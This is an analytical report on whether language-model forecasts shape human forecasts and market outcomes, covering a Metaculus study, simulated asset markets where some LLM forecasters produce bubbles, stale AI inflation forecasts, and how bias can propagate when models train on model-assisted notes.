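The estimate of *c*, which measures how far the crowd moved towards the models' forecast, was 0.023 (95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073). If the models' forecast was 10 points higher than the crowd's, the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards it, which is not distinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Spiro suggests about 500 questions would be enough to detect it reliably, but the published standard error implies about 1,300.

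The interval rules out anything close to the 30% weight in the example. However, people had had only two months to use ChatGPT, and nobody on Metaculus could have consulted the models in Spiro's test, which were not yet available. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in 2026.

#### Errors by topic

Spiro also tested whether the crowd's errors came to resemble the models' errors across five topics. The table gives average errors in percentage points, as outcome minus forecast (the opposite of Spiro's sign), for questions that resolved before and after November 2022. The number of questions is in brackets:

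| Topic | Models | Crowd before | Crowd after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | −24.9 | −25.0 (16) | +8.1 (8) |
| Society | −16.7 | −13.3 (31) | −2.7 (15) |
| Health | −12.1 | +1.6 (34) | −16.8 (6) |
| Economics | −7.9 | −0.1 (20) | −1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | −7.4 | −6.8 (90) | +6.5 (19) |

Across the five topics, the correlation between the crowd's errors and the models' errors fell from 0.87 to −0.28. It should have risen if the crowd had absorbed the models' biases. Spiro concludes that the models inherited biases people already had.

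Five topics are too few to support that conclusion. Leaving out technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period, reduces the first correlation to about 0.55. The later averages are very noisy, since health has only six questions and technology eight. The change in the correlation could easily be due to chance, according to a permutation test.

Part of the first correlation also arises because both sets of errors are measured against the same outcomes, as with the correlations between models' errors. The table has only one set of model errors for both periods. If Spiro calculated it from all the questions, about three-quarters of which came from the earlier period, the models' errors would look more like the crowd's earlier errors than its later ones.

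### When forecasts change the outcome

Forecasts of the weather don't change the weather, but forecasts of a share price can change the price. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this with 15 language models in a simulated market that Cars Hommes and colleagues had designed for people in 2008. Six forecasters predict the price of an asset over 50 periods and earn more the closer they are. The price in each period depends on their average forecast for the next one:

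price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the future dividends are worth. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193. The forecasters are then off by only 7, although the price is more than three times what the asset is worth. Forecast errors alone would hide most of this mistake.

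Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. People produced one in five of six markets. When all six forecasters were copies of the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles:

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
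| OLMO3-7B-Think | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |

Most of these bubbles grew faster than people's and took longer to deflate. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or near 60. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

More reasoning didn't always make the market more stable. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only when its reasoning was turned on. Saxena and colleagues suggest that, to produce bubbles, a model has to be capable enough to project accelerating growth, but not so capable that it works out the asset's value and keeps forecasting it.

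Earlier experiments were more reassuring. Older models tended to produce fewer bubbles than people, as in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025). *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) compared markets where high forecasts raise the price with markets where they lower it, for example because farmers who expect a high price plant more. Both people and models followed trends in the first kind of market, but not clearly in the second.

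#### Mixed markets

Saxena and colleagues also ran 50 markets with six different models. Bubbles formed in about half of these markets, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves.

The calmer models can't hold the price down, and they make large errors if they try. If five forecasters predict 500 and the sixth predicts 60, the price is about 409, so the sixth forecast is far too low. When Saxena and colleagues put GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, each started near 60 and then switched to following the trend. The other forecasters' behaviour justified this extrapolation, so it wasn't a bias.

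Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts and earned more than GPT-5 Mini, but bubbles grew and burst faster when it was in the market. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious and slowed the bubbles down. Hansen and Lee suggested that AI trading could lead to fewer bubbles because their models did not follow the crowd. These results make that less certain, since a model that produces few bubbles when trading with copies of itself may still follow a trend that other models start.

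Some of the models had also learned about the experiment in training. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the price formula, which nobody had given it, so its forecast of 60 may have come partly from memory. Real markets also differ from the experiment because traders can bet against a price they think is too high, and many traders don't use language models.

#### Inflation

Inflation could also respond to forecasts. Workers who expect higher prices ask for higher wages, and firms that expect higher costs raise their prices sooner. A language model would need many users to affect inflation this way, but it may get them. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group report which found that 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money.

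The forecasts those people get may be out of date. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, asked ChatGPT for real-time forecasts of US inflation and found them largely inaccurate and stale, although its forecasts in simulated past periods had matched standard benchmarks. If many households and firms relied on stale forecasts, their expectations would respond late when inflation rose or fell. That could slow a rise in inflation at first, and later slow its fall. This is conjecture, since the study did not measure how the forecasts affected people who read them.

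### Training on the results

Notes that analysts write with a model's help may end up in the training data of later models, such as Samaya's. Simply copying a bias through this loop doesn't make it grow.

Suppose analysts' own earnings forecasts are 5% too high, and they give 30% weight to an unbiased model. Their published forecasts are then 3.5% too high. If the next model copies those forecasts exactly, it is also 3.5% too high, and analysts who give it the same weight publish forecasts that are 4.55% too high. Over further rounds, the bias approaches 5% but never exceeds it, so the loop gradually undoes the first model's reduction of the human bias.

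The bias can grow past 5% only if something exaggerates it. If each new model were 1.5 times as biased as the forecasts it learned from, the published forecasts would end up about 6.4% too high and the models about 9.5% too high. Training on outcomes reduces the bias, because the earnings that companies later report don't contain the analysts' bias.

The loop would also make it harder to find out where a bias came from. If analysts and a model make the same error in 2026, the model may have learned it from analysts, or the analysts may have taken it from a model. Human forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch are therefore a better record of how people forecast on their own.
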